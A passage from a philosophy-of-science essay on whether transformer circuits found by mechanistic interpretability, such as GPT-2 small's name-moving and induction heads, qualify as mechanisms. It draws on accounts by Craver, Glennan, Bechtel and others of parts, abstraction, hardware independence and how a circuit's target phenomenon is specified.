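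Addition combines the heads within a layer very loosely. The heads run in parallel, so swapping heads 9.6 and 9.9 would change only their labels. In that respect, a layer's attention output is an aggregate, like the mass of a sandpile. The network as a whole is more than an aggregate because it also matches queries with keys, applies a softmax that lowers attention to some positions when it raises attention to others, and applies nonlinear functions in the MLPs. An account of the two-name circuit that mentioned only which vectors the heads add would leave out how the S-inhibition heads affect the name movers, because that effect passes through the softmax.

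Writing to the stream can either add information or remove it. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some heads and neurons read information from the stream and write back its negative, which clears space for later use. This is still vector addition, but a useful description of the mechanism has to identify it as deletion. In Craver's diagram of a mechanism, each φ stands for the specific activity of a part, and "adds a vector" is about as informative as saying that a protein "changes shape".

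### One head, several jobs

In a 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found heads that meet their definition of an induction head and also do more sophisticated things. One head, given a sentence in English, French and German, attends from each word of a translation to the word that should come next in the earlier version. It scores high on prefix matching on random tokens (0.85) but low on copying (0.20). Another handles lists in which a month followed by an animal is labeled 0, a month followed by a fruit is labeled 1, and so on. It puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the correct category.

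A broader description may cover all of these cases. Olsson and colleagues suggest that the heads match and copy things that are similar in some more abstract representation, and that identical tokens are a special case. Each head would then have one activity, which looks different only because its inputs differ.

The induction heads in the two-name circuit are different. They attend exactly as the definition predicts, from the second "John" to the word after the first. But later heads use their output as a pointer, whereas in ordinary induction the output helps predict the next word. We should therefore distinguish a part's activity from its role in a particular mechanism. Calcium ions, for example, trigger both transmitter release and muscle contraction in much the same way, by binding to a protein.

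Neither reply works for successor heads. These heads turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", and He and colleagues collect findings that the same heads also complete acronyms and compare numbers. No one has given a single activity that covers all of this. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that ablating such a head disrupts several functions at once, so a drop in performance shows that the head is important without showing what it does. The paper also suggests that the problem grows with model size, as larger models pack more into each head. If so, tidy tables like those for GPT-2 small will be harder to draw up for the models people now use. For those models, one has to either describe a head's activity separately for each kind of input or conclude that the head is a container for smaller parts.

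### Where the definitions disagree

The mechanists would all accept the two-name circuit as at least a sketch of a mechanism. Their definitions give different answers about its parts.

Of these accounts, Glennan's (1996) best supports treating attention heads as parts, because it requires that parts be removable. One can study a head outside its network by copying its four matrices into another program and feeding it any vectors. A direction removed from its network is just a list of numbers, because its significance lies in the matrices that read and write it. The attention units of He and colleagues are an intermediate case. They have their own weights, but these belong to the substitute, and the original network has no separate piece that corresponds to a unit divided between two heads.

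Machamer, Darden and Craver treat activities as just as important as entities. On their account, an attention head that nobody can interpret is at best a candidate component of a mechanism, because we have identified the entity but not its activity. Most heads in GPT-2 are in this position, by a count He and colleagues cite. The definition also requires regular changes from set-up to finishing conditions. A successor head behaves regularly only if the set-up conditions include the kind of text the model is reading. This is a reason to prefer narrower units, each with one activity under one set of conditions, even though they can't be separated from the rest of the network.

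Bechtel and Abrahamsen's account most readily allows units that span several heads. On their account, researchers can first identify the operations that a phenomenon requires and then look for the parts that perform them. Rabiza explains that they may count a part as real before anyone has observed it directly, provided they later show that something in the system performs the operation. So two heads can share an induction operation for "you". Bechtel and Abrahamsen also say that an operation typically involves one part that carries it out and another that it changes. Features fit naturally here as states of the part that changes.

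Glennan's 2017 minimal definition admits all of the candidates, so it does not help researchers choose among them. This would not be a problem for Williams and colleagues, who do not expect a single correct way to divide a network. They argue that researchers should judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

This is sensible, but the divisions can still compete because they bear on the same experiments. Suppose someone removes head 5.7 from Pythia-160M. If the parts are heads, the model has lost one part that does induction, and we would expect induction to get worse on texts of all kinds. If the parts are He and colleagues' units, the model has lost about half of the unit for "you", along with the shares of any other units that run through that head, while the rest of the "you" unit remains in head 5.0. Dividing the layer into units gives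 a more detailed prediction about which texts the model will handle worse, but it also gives about 6,000 parts for that layer, compared with 12 heads.

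## Can something as abstract as a neural network contain a mechanism?

A calcium channel sits at a particular spot in the membrane, and if it were much farther from the vesicles, transmitter release would slow down or fail. An attention head has no fixed physical location of this kind, because a trained network is a list of weights with instructions for multiplying and adding, and any hardware that can follow the instructions can run it. A strict mechanist may therefore doubt that a network has parts in the relevant sense, even if the vocabulary of entities and activities seems to fit its circuits.

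The philosophers' own texts give grounds for this doubt. Machamer, Darden and Craver characterize entities by properties such as location, structure and orientation, and activities by where they happen, how fast and for how long. In his 2007 book, Craver also requires explanations to be complete. As Rabiza states the requirement, an explanation must detail every causally relevant part and operation, without gaps or placeholders, and include the structural details at each relevant level. A network's specification includes no such details about hardware. To meet the standard, one would have to add what Marcin Miłkowski calls an instantiation blueprint, an account of how a physical system carries out the computation.

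According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the new mechanists offered mechanism as a material alternative to the formal, content-neutral accounts of the logical empiricists. Given that history, it would also be surprising if a piece of mathematics counted as a mechanism.

### One head on two chips

Head 9.9 of GPT-2 small, one of the name movers in the two-name circuit, consists of 196,608 numbers in four matrices of 49,152 each. Even the published file of weights doesn't keep them together. For each layer, the file has one table of 768 by 2,304 numbers that holds the query, key and value weights of all 12 heads, and head 9.9's are in three strips of 64 columns.

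If someone moves the model to a different make of chip, the new chip stores the numbers at other addresses and may add them in another order, but head 9.9 still attends to "Mary" and copies it. Even during a single run, no region of silicon is reserved for head 9.9, because the circuits that multiply its numbers also multiply numbers for the other heads.

Engineers often split the matrices of large models across several chips. With two chips, A could hold the first 384 columns of the query matrix and the first half of each token's vector, and B could hold the rest. The head's query is then a sum of two terms, one from each chip:

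$$q = W_Q\,x = W_Q^{(A)}x^{(A)} + W_Q^{(B)}x^{(B)}$$

Suppose a token's vector has only four entries, (1, 2, 3, −1), and one row of the query matrix is (2, 0, 1, 1). The corresponding entry of the query is 2 + 0 + 3 − 1 = 4. Chip A computes the first two terms and gets 2, chip B computes the last two and gets 2, and neither has the query entry until they add their results. Keys and values work the same way, and each chip can produce half of the vector that the head writes to the residual stream, so neither chip contains the whole head.

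An ablation that replaces the head's output with its average changes the model's preference for "Mary" by the same amount on any hardware, apart from small rounding differences. Destroying chip B would instead remove half of the terms from every such sum in every head. If parts must have a fixed place, the parts are chips and memory cells, and the description leaves out the two-name circuit, which predicts what the model will do.

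Rabiza notes a rare exception, neuromorphic hardware, which can give each artificial neuron a physical counterpart. If a mechanism needed parts with fixed locations, a network could gain a mechanism by being moved to such a chip and lose it by being moved back, even though every ablation gave the same result. A strict mechanist can accept this, since the physical mechanism does change. But then the dispute is about the hardware, which interpretability researchers were not making claims about.

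Many mechanists have a looser standard for what counts as a part. Some distinguish parts by their activities, so that a part is whatever makes an intelligible contribution to the phenomenon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes the idea of a "physical" part as a promissory note that needs further analysis. One of its examples of a mechanism is the greenhouse effect, whose parts include gases spread throughout the atmosphere. Each run of an attention head has a physical location, as those gases do, so the head lacks only a location that stays the same from run to run.

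### Circuits as mechanism sketches

Rabiza, whose chapter first circulated as a preprint in 2024, has two replies to the objection. One treats a network as a *mechanism sketch*, an idea from Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver's 2011 paper on cognitive psychology. Psychologists often explain a capacity by dividing it into simpler ones. They might divide remembering a phone number into encoding, storing and retrieving it, without identifying what in the brain does each. Philosophers call this functional analysis, and many had considered it distinct from mechanistic explanation.

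Piccinini and Craver argued that a functional analysis is a mechanistic explanation with some of the structure left out, and that it becomes a full one once the structure is filled in. In a blog post about the paper, *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, Piccinini calls functional analyses "elliptical mechanistic explanations" and concludes that psychologists and neuroscientists describe the same mechanisms.

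Rabiza applies this to networks. One can define a network's inputs, outputs and algorithm without mentioning a physical substrate, but the algorithm still limits what the substrate can be. A physical system that runs it must have enough independent states, tell them apart reliably, and change them in the right order. To run head 9.9, a system must keep track of nearly 200,000 weights and be able to multiply, add and calculate a softmax. A person with a desk calculator could do this, but a light switch has too few states. Rabiza adds that constraining the hardware without describing it is enough for explaining AI systems, because people can usually evaluate or improve an algorithm without detailed physical information.

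That last step goes beyond the 2011 paper. Barberis's *Functional Analyses, Mechanistic Explanations, and Explanatory Tradeoffs* divides Piccinini and Craver's position into three theses: functional analysis and mechanistic explanation are the same kind of explanation, functional analysis is a form of mechanistic explanation, and functional analyses are *unsatisfactory* sketches. Barberis calls the third thesis Subordination. Piccinini and Craver therefore use "sketch" partly as a criticism. Rabiza uses the word without the criticism, and that change needs a separate justification.

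The comparison with psychology also fails because the two kinds of sketch would be completed differently. To complete a psychologist's account of memory, neuroscientists look for the brain regions and cells that do the encoding and storing. Completing an account of head 9.9 in the same sense would mean describing voltages in a particular chip. That description would be false of another chip, and it would not help anyone understand why the model prefers "Mary".

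Critics of Piccinini and Craver's 2011 argument have made a similar point about psychology. In *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation* (2011), Daniel Weiskopf argued that some models of object recognition and categorization are not mechanistic but still meet the standards for good explanations. *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* instead questions how Piccinini and Craver defend their key premise, because they rely on claims about what functional analyses *should* be.

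The most useful version of the argument for our purposes is in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument* (Rumana 2025), which defends it for full explanations of individual events but not for explanations of general types of behaviour. A full explanation of one event must include everything the event depended on, including the objects involved, so an account that omits them is incomplete. But people may perform the same mental operations with somewhat different neural structures, so an explanation of a general type of behaviour is better if it cites the operations, which are stable, rather than the structures.

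Rumana thinks it also fails for contrastive questions, which ask why one thing happened rather than another. Rumana's example, taken from Lawrence Shapiro, is a 1969 experiment by Saul Sternberg. Participants saw a list of numbers and, after a delay, had to say whether a test number had been on it. They took equally long to answer "yes" and "no". If they had stopped searching at the first match, they would have answered "yes" faster on average, so Sternberg inferred that they checked the whole list every time. This explains why the response times were equal rather than different without mentioning any part of the brain.

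Rumana writes about human behaviour, but the distinctions also apply to circuits. The account of the two-name circuit is general, because it covers many sentences and every machine that runs GPT-2 small. It is also contrastive, because the researchers measured how much the model favoured "Mary" *over* "John". By Rumana's reasoning, leaving out the chip does not make the account deficient. The sketch argument applies only to a single run, such as the one that produced "Mary" on a certain machine at a certain moment. A full explanation of that event would include the chip's voltages.

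This protects circuits from the charge of incompleteness but weakens Rabiza's reply. If the account of a circuit is complete without the hardware, the circuit's own entities, activities and organization must make the account mechanistic, because it is not a sketch of a hardware mechanism.

### Functional mechanisms and their medium

Rabiza's other reply, which comes from Piccinini's 2015 book *Physical Computation*, meets this need. The book analyses computers as *functional mechanisms*. *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025) defines these as mechanisms with teleofunctions, or purposes, such as a heart's purpose of pumping blood. A computing mechanism also follows a rule that maps its inputs and internal states to outputs, and it can follow the rule in different media. The states it manipulates, which Piccinini calls vehicles, matter only in how they differ from one another.

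*Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* distinguishes medium independence, or medium flexibility, from multiple realizability. A function is multiply realizable if it can be performed on the same medium in different ways. A mousetrap may use a spring, glue or a cage, but it has to catch a mouse. An attention head has no such fixed medium, and its numbers could be voltages, magnetic states or gear positions. Transmitter release is like the mousetrap, since the synapse has to release a chemical. A computer is therefore a better model for neural networks than the standard examples of mechanisms in neuroscience.

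For Rabiza, a network's entities are medium-independent vehicles, such as strings of digits, and its activities are the manipulations of these vehicles according to a function learned in training. Rabiza supports this with a passage in which Piccinini extends functional mechanisms to Turing machines that nobody has built. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer in which a device moves along a tape divided into squares, reading and writing symbols. Piccinini observes that its definition gives it spatiotemporal components with functions and an organization, and that the components' activities explain what it computes. If an unbuilt Turing machine can therefore have a mechanism, the same might be true of a neural network that exists only on paper.

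The passage supports only a weaker claim. The definition of a Turing machine describes components in space and time, but a machine that hasn't been built has never moved its read-write device. Activities, as Machamer, Darden and Craver define them, produce changes, and nothing changes in a definition. Rabiza compares a mathematically defined computing system to a geometric triangle, and its implementations to triangular objects. This is a good comparison, but it counts against calling the mathematical network a mechanism, because a geometric triangle can't cause changes either.

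Hochstein warns that philosophers often confuse mechanisms with representations of mechanisms, and separating the two removes most of the difficulty here. The weights and equations are a representation. The running network is a physical process in which activations take on values and affect later activations, and it contains a mechanism that the representation describes. This view also fits the requirement in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) that the field's explanations be ontic, because the running network, unlike a file of numbers, produces an answer.

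Piccinini's teleofunctions, or purposes, raise a separate problem. Engineers build computers to compute, so a chip that flips a digit in memory has failed at its purpose. But when GPT-2 small wrongly answers "John", the hardware may have worked perfectly. Nobody designed head 9.9 to move names, and Rabiza acknowledges that designers often do not anticipate the roles components acquire in training. One could say that training gave the head its purpose by keeping weights that reduced errors, much as natural selection is said to give hearts theirs. The reply does not have to settle this, because Glennan's minimal definition of a mechanism does not require a function. It needs only the medium-independent parts from Piccinini, and these do not depend on each head having a purpose.

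### How much detail does an explanation need?

Many readers took Craver to hold that more detail always makes a better explanation. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he denies this, pointing out that an ideally complete explanation would often be very unwieldy and that scientists have legitimate practical reasons to omit details. On this view, a complete explanation is still the ideal, and scientists omit details for convenience.

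Levy and Bechtel (2013), in *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms*, argue that scientists sometimes explain a mechanism's behaviour by its pattern of causal connections, using tools such as graph theory, and that these explanations work because they leave out the specifics of the parts. Their example is network motifs, small wiring patterns that recur in biological networks. In one common motif, gene X switches on gene Y, and gene Z switches on only when the products of both X and Y are present. Z therefore starts late, because Y's product takes time to build up, and brief pulses of X don't switch it on. Z stops as soon as X does. Any genes with these connections behave this way.

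Similarly, the explanation of the induction circuit depends on one head writing into the keys of a later head, and applies to any model with that arrangement. However, biologists abstract away from which genes fill the positions in a motif, but they still assume that some genes do. Levy and Bechtel's argument likewise lets researchers ignore which hardware runs a network, but it does not show that a mechanism could exist without hardware.

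In 2020 Craver and David Kaplan gave the mechanists' answer in *Are More Details Better?* They argue that adding relevant details improves an explanation, but adding irrelevant ones does not. Which details are relevant depends on the contrast we want to explain. Rumana illustrates this with the death of Socrates. If we ask why he died rather than lived, the relevant detail is that his drink contained poison. If we ask about his death as a whole, everything that made a difference to it is relevant, which is a much longer list.

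This test can be applied to the chip. Let $m(x)$ be the margin by which the network favours "Mary" over "John" on sentence $x$ in exact arithmetic. A real chip $h$ keeps only a limited number of digits, so it gives

$$m_h(x) = m(x) + \varepsilon_h(x)$$

where $\varepsilon_h(x)$ is the rounding error. The error varies with the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,000 if one adds from the left, because each 4 disappears in rounding, and to 1,010 if one adds the two 4s first. The chip can change the model's preference only if the error has the opposite sign to the margin and is larger. The average margin in the two-name task is 3.55, and at ordinary precision rounding errors are a tiny fraction of that. The hardware is therefore irrelevant to why the model prefers "Mary" on a typical sentence, and Craver and Kaplan's standard does not require an explanation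 to include it.

In a near-tie between two words, though, the order of additions could decide the answer, and an explanation of why two machines gave different answers would have to include it. Rabiza allows for exceptions where hardware matters, such as running a language model on a smartphone or recognizing images in an autonomous vehicle with inadequate processors. Rabiza also concedes that the mechanistic strategy usually does not provide what Kathleen Creel calls run transparency, knowledge of how a program ran on particular hardware with particular data. The location of the weights in memory may be a large part of the explanation for why an answer took ten seconds.

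By the same standard, leaving out details of the network itself is a more serious fault. Machamer, Darden and Craver distinguish a *sketch*, which has gaps that nobody can yet fill, from a *schema*, an abstract description that one can fill in with known parts and activities. A circuit is a schema with respect to the hardware, because chip designers know how their chips multiply, but it is often a sketch with respect to the network. For instance, the account of the two-name circuit omits the MLPs and the exact form of the position signal. These details help explain why the model prefers "Mary", so omitting them is a defect. Rabiza's defence of sketches covers only missing physical details.

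Researchers can fill such gaps without examining the hardware. Rabiza describes how OpenAI researchers studied neurons that detect curves in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. By 2021 they had traced these neurons back through the earlier layers, where simple edge detectors feed into detectors of lines and then of curves. They then set the weights of a blank network by hand to follow this account, and its curve detectors responded much like the original ones. Nothing in the procedure depended on the chip. But the study covered a family of ten neurons in a 22-layer network, and in 2026 Rabiza still thought that this kind of analysis might only be practical for small subsystems.

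## What exactly is the phenomenon that a circuit explains?

By Craver and Kaplan's standard, one must say what an explanation should explain before one can tell which details it needs. The same is true of a mechanism's parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a "consequential truism" that every mechanism is a mechanism of some phenomenon, and holds that whether a thing is part of the mechanism depends on its relevance to that phenomenon. For example, an explanation of how a nerve ending releases transmitter once can omit the protein pumps that refill empty vesicles, but an explanation of how the same nerve ending keeps releasing transmitter for ten minutes has to include them.

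According to the encyclopedia, Marie Kaiser and Beate Krickel describe a phenomenon as an object engaged in some occurrence, such as a cell contracting. For a circuit, the object is a network and the occurrence is something it does with a certain kind of text. Researchers usually give this behavior a short name, such as "indirect object identification", and the name can cover more behavior than their experiments test.

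### Lumping, splitting and revising

In *Explaining the Brain*, Craver describes two ways to get a phenomenon wrong. Researchers *lump* when they treat several phenomena as one, as they did with memory. After surgeons removed parts of Henry Molaison's temporal lobes in 1953, he could no longer form lasting memories of events, yet he got better from day to day at tracing a star that he saw only in a mirror. Memory therefore has no single mechanism. Researchers *split* when they treat one phenomenon as several. Burning, rusting and breathing seemed to have little in common until chemists in the late eighteenth century recognized that all three combine something with oxygen.

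Thinking harder at the start doesn't always prevent these errors. William Bechtel and Robert Richardson argued in *Discovering Complexity* (1993) that scientists often find out what the phenomenon is by studying the parts, and then have to redescribe it. In one of their cases, geneticists began by asking how genes determine visible traits, such as the colour of a fly's eyes, and ended up asking how genes direct the making of enzymes.

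Williams and colleagues recommend that interpretability researchers study a model's behaviour for its own sake, including edge cases and patterns of breakdown, because such studies reveal new phenomena to explain and rule out some explanations. Much circuit research has used behaviour more narrowly, as a score that drops when researchers ablate the right component.

### What fixes a circuit's target

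Three choices determine what a circuit is a circuit *for*: a set of prompts, a contrast, and a measure of the output. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, write the behaviour as

$$Q(x_0, x_1) = M(x_1) - M(x_0)$$

Here $x_1$ is the prompt of interest, $x_0$ is the contrasting prompt, and $M$ is the measure. For example, to study how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects, one might use "The book on the table" as $x_1$, "The books on the table" as $x_0$, and the probability of singular verbs minus that of plural verbs as $M$. To test a circuit, the researchers let its connections respond to $x_1$ and hold all the others at the values they have on $x_0$. The circuit's faithfulness to the behaviour is its $Q$ divided by the whole model's, and the ideal score is 1.

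An invented model with three components, P, C and R, shows how much depends on these choices. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it scores three possible next words: "Mary", "John" and "the". P adds 2 to every name when the sentence calls for a person. C adds 3 to each name that has already appeared. R subtracts 4 from any name that has appeared twice. "Mary" therefore gets 2 + 3 = 5, "John" gets 2 + 3 − 4 = 1, and "the" stays at 0. Three researchers ask how the model arrives at "Mary".

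| Contrasting prompt | Measure | Original | Contrast | $Q$ | Component that accounts for $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, **Mary** gave a drink to | "Mary" minus "John" | 4 | −4 | 8 | R |
| When **Alice and Bob** went to the store, **Bob** gave a drink to | "Mary" minus "the" | 5 | 2 | 3 | C |
| When Mary and John went to the store, John **drove** to | "Mary" minus "the" | 5 | 3 | 2 | P |

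Each researcher finds a one-component circuit with a perfect faithfulness score, and the three circuits share no components. All three researchers are right. One circuit explains why the model outputs "Mary" rather than "John", another why it outputs a name from this sentence, and the third why it outputs a name at all. A researcher would be wrong only if they claimed that their circuit explained all three facts.

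In a real network such as GPT-2 small, the three targets would share components, because the heads that deal with the repeated name work by redirecting the heads that copy names. But Wang and colleagues faced the same choices when they mapped the two-name circuit. They measured the margin between the two names' scores, so a component that raised both scores equally would not have affected the result.

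Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) state in *Position* the general rule that an intervention supports only a claim about how one kind of change affects one measure over one set of prompts. For example, if disabling a component stops a model from refusing harmful requests, this shows that the component affects refusal under the conditions tested. It does not show that researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the result will hold for a new kind of request.

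### Changing the sentences

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the two-name circuit on sentences that it should not be able to handle. On the usual account, the circuit discards the name that occurs twice and outputs the other. Inserting "Mary was happy" between the two clauses makes both names occur twice, so this procedure gives no answer. Another variant also adds "Mary sat on a bench", which makes "Mary" the most repeated name. The researchers generated 200 prompts of each kind.

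| Prompts | Margin for the right name, full model | Margin, original circuit alone | Circuit's margin divided by model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Right name twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Right name three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The model did worse on the new sentences but still ranked the right name higher, by odds of about eight to one when that name occurred twice. The circuit on its own did better than the model. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers isolate a circuit, which is to replace every connection outside it with an average value. The original circuit contains no connection from the second "Mary" to the heads that detect duplicates. Only the second "John" could trigger those heads, so the isolated circuit always suppressed "John". In the intact model, both repeated names trigger them. The original sentences didn't reveal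 this flaw because only one name repeats in them.

The researchers then searched for circuits again on the new sentences. In each case they found the same 26 heads and the original 110 connections, plus 10 more connections when the right name occurred twice and 20 more when it occurred three times. The enlarged circuits recover a little under 80% of the model's margin, so the explanation is incomplete. Still, the result is good evidence against splitting. The model doesn't use a separate mechanism for the longer sentences, and "discard the name that occurs twice" was too narrow a description of what the heads do.

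Later work that looks inside the connections is less reassuring. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for every prompt in the two-name task. The prompts had 15 different wordings, and the correct name came first in some and second in others. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clean groups by name order, and wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits grouped by wording.

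The name mover 9.9 appears in both of GPT-2 small's groups and does the same job, but it receives different signals. When the right name comes second, four heads mark it with a signal labelled "second item in a parallel pair", which 9.9 uses to find the name. When the right name comes first, 9.9 can't use that signal and relies on vaguer cues about repeated structure. Franco and colleagues used a language model to write and grade these labels, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a description that fitted better than chance, so the labels are tentative, though the grouping does not depend on them.

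GPT-2 small therefore has one mechanism for the task if we distinguish mechanisms by their attention heads, and two if we distinguish them by their signals. Craver anticipated this difficulty in a 2009 paper on natural kinds. Scientists often split a phenomenon when they discover that two mechanisms underlie it, but whether there are two depends on how finely one describes them, and Craver thought human interests help settle how many there are.

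Wu and colleagues are more pessimistic. They found a circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb sentences in GPT-2 small and measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The sentence templates fell into two groups, with heavy overlap between circuits in the same group and almost none between circuits from different groups. Templates also affected the circuits in the two-name task and a number-comparison task, and in Pythia-160M as well as GPT-2 small. Because people can phrase a task in countless ways, they doubt that anyone can find a comprehensive circuit for it.

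They also tested whether models trained to have mostly zero weights, which makes circuits smaller, would use a single circuit for all phrasings of a task. The circuits for different phrasings did overlap more as the weights became sparser. But so did the circuits for entirely different tasks, so the overlap may only mean that each remaining part is used for more tasks.

### Changing the task or the model

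Finding that different phenomena share a mechanism may be a reason to redescribe them as one. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares the two-name task with one in which the model reads a list of coloured objects and must give the colour of one of them. In GPT-2 medium, the two circuits shared about 78% of their attention heads. The model often got the colour wrong, but its accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7% when the researchers adjusted four heads to act as they do in the two-name task.

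This suggests that both tasks are instances of a more general phenomenon, choosing one item from a list by suppressing the others. Merullo and colleagues picked the colour task because its solution looked similar, so the overlap is weak evidence about tasks in general. In preliminary work, circuits for comparing numbers and for naming capital cities had virtually no overlap with the two-name circuit.

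More recent experiments show why shared heads are weak evidence by themselves. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) identifies circuits for six tasks and compares the damage to each task from ablating its own circuit with the damage from ablating the other tasks' circuits. When the circuits were made of whole components, there was no difference on average. Ablating a task's own circuit did more damage when the circuits were made of neurons or learned features, by 29.7% and 28.3% of baseline accuracy respectively.

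Ablating only the components that belonged to one task's circuit and not to another's usually hurt the other task as much as the first. Addition was the one exception. Removing its distinctive components eliminated 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% elsewhere. Many heads in a published circuit may therefore be there because the model needs them for almost everything. The colour experiment is stronger evidence than a count of shared heads, because the adjustment carried a specific activity from one task to the other.

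One can also hold the task fixed and change the network. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits through training, over 300 billion tokens of text, in Pythia models with between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. Individual heads gained and lost roles during training, but the overall procedure stayed much the same and recurred across model sizes. One would hope to see this if "choosing the right name" is a real phenomenon with a stable kind of mechanism.

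Conversely, one behavior can have several mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Mahaut and Franzon that models repeat text through quite different internal computations, although the repetition looks alike from outside. Looking for a single "repetition circuit" would lump these computations together.

### When the circuit changes and the mechanism does not

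Makou and colleagues asked whether circuits that look different are different mechanisms. They used a pure copying task in which the model saw five random words, a target word, ten distracting words, and then the first five words again, and had to produce the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands in the training text and added a mixture of all four as a control. They extracted circuits three times for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

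Rarer words gave larger circuits in all but the smallest model, and circuits from the same frequency band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, however, the overlap between bands was 0.366, and two extractions from the same band, with freshly sampled words, overlapped by only 0.385. Most of the variation came from repeating the procedure, so the difference in overlap is weak evidence that the models process rare and common words differently.

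To test what the extra connections did, the researchers then took the connections found in every condition, added those unique to one band, and measured accuracy on all the bands. The additions helped the other bands between 81% and 97% as much as the band they came from. In every model except the smallest, connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues call the apparent difference "phantom specialization". They argue that the network has several redundant routes, that a method that deletes connections one at a time has to keep some of them, and that a slight change in the input can change which ones it keeps.

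A null result like this is informative only if the test can detect real differences. The researchers therefore trained small models on an artificial task in which one cue meant "copy from the prompt" and another meant "answer from memory". Direct ablations showed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the procedure that had given the null result correctly found two mechanisms in them. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave the same result as the copying task. However, the study compared connections between whole heads and MLPs, so it can't rule out differences in the signals those connections carry, the kind Franco and colleagues found.

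Circuits made of features may behave similarly. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced how models build up representations of concepts such as toxicity and sentiment over 100 prompts each. The circuits differed from prompt to prompt at the edges, but the features most predictive of the concept appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. This supports a common core, but because a random feature is an easy baseline to beat, it doesn't show how much of each circuit that core makes up.

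### Artefacts or ordinary choices?

All of these circuits depend on the choice of prompts, contrast and measure. One may conclude that circuits are artefacts of those choices. Wu and colleagues come close to this conclusion when they remark that "tasks" may be an artificial concept, while templates are the concrete data that models process.

Mechanists already accept that the boundaries of a mechanism depend on the questions we ask. Craver set out this view, which he calls perspectivalism, in his 2013 essay *Functions and Mechanisms*. On this view, our interests determine which phenomenon we explain, and the phenomenon determines the mechanism's boundary. For example, a heart pumps blood and also makes a sound. A cardiologist with a stethoscope cares about the closing of the valves, while a physiologist measuring output needs the whole cycle of contraction. Our interests lead us to study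 the sound, but it is a matter of fact that the valves contribute to it.

Perspectivalism justifies much of the variation. The three circuits in the invented example differ because they answer different questions, and circuits for different tasks may differ for the same reason. But perspectivalism does not justify the variation that Makou and colleagues found within a single band, because drawing a second random sample of equally common words does not change the question. In the largest model, about three-fifths of the connections that appear in either of two circuits from the same band appear in only one of them. Most mechanists should say that the researchers never established those connections as parts of the mechanism.

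Joshi and colleagues illustrate the remaining ambiguity with two iron filings, one of them magnetized, that look and weigh the same until someone brings a magnet near. The magnetism was there all along, but detecting it takes the right tool. Likewise, a given set of interventions can only narrow the candidates to a class of explanations that fit equally well. On this view, researchers should report what the members of the class share, such as the core connections in the copying task, and shouldn't present one member as the mechanism.

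Experiments can help decide between the two views. If circuits are artefacts, they should keep changing when researchers vary only the sample, the search method or the cut-off for deleting connections, and they should be of little help in predicting behaviour on new prompts. If the choice of phenomenon is what matters, repeated extractions should settle on a common core, and circuits for different phenomena should fail when researchers swap them. The evidence so far is mixed. The core in the copying task and the recurrence of the same procedure across Pythia models favour the mechanists, while the complete lists of connections look more like artefacts. For the subject–verb templates, the low overlap does not settle the question, because no one has systematically tested whether the circuit for one group works on the other. Wu and colleagues report one case in which a circuit that should have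 encouraged plural verbs encouraged singular ones on another sentence.

They also propose defining a task as the set of inputs that engage the same circuit, instead of choosing a task first and then looking for its circuit. This resembles the revision of a phenomenon in light of its parts that Bechtel and Richardson describe. But if tasks are defined this way, no circuit can have counterexamples, because any sentence that a circuit can't handle would belong to a different task. Splitting one task into two should therefore also require a difference in behaviour that researchers can measure without referring to circuits.

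The order of the names in GPT-2 small is a good candidate for a distinction between two phenomena. Franco and colleagues traced signals and found that the circuits split into two groups by name order. Nainani and colleagues independently found that the model has a larger margin when the right name comes first, at least in sentences where both names occur twice. If the model also learned the two orders at different points in training and made different mistakes on them, "indirect object identification" would name two phenomena. If the model treated the orders alike, and signals from one order worked when researchers patched them into the other, there would be one phenomenon, and the two groups of circuits would reflect the tracing method more than the model.

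## How can one tell whether a component belongs to a circuit?

Once researchers have specified a phenomenon, they must work out which parts of the system produce it. When a roundworm is touched on the head, some of its neurons and muscles make it back away. Its gut cells do not contribute to the movement. The worm also needs oxygen to back away, but we would not count oxygen as part of the mechanism. Constitutive relevance is the relation that these neurons and muscles have to the movement and that the gut cells and oxygen lack.

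The same problem arises for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. All of them run on every prompt, so being active does not qualify a head for the two-name circuit. Wang and colleagues assigned 26 heads to that circuit. Craver set a demanding standard for such lists. *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025) quotes him as saying that a good constitutive explanation describes "all and only" the relevant components and their organization.

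### Craver's test

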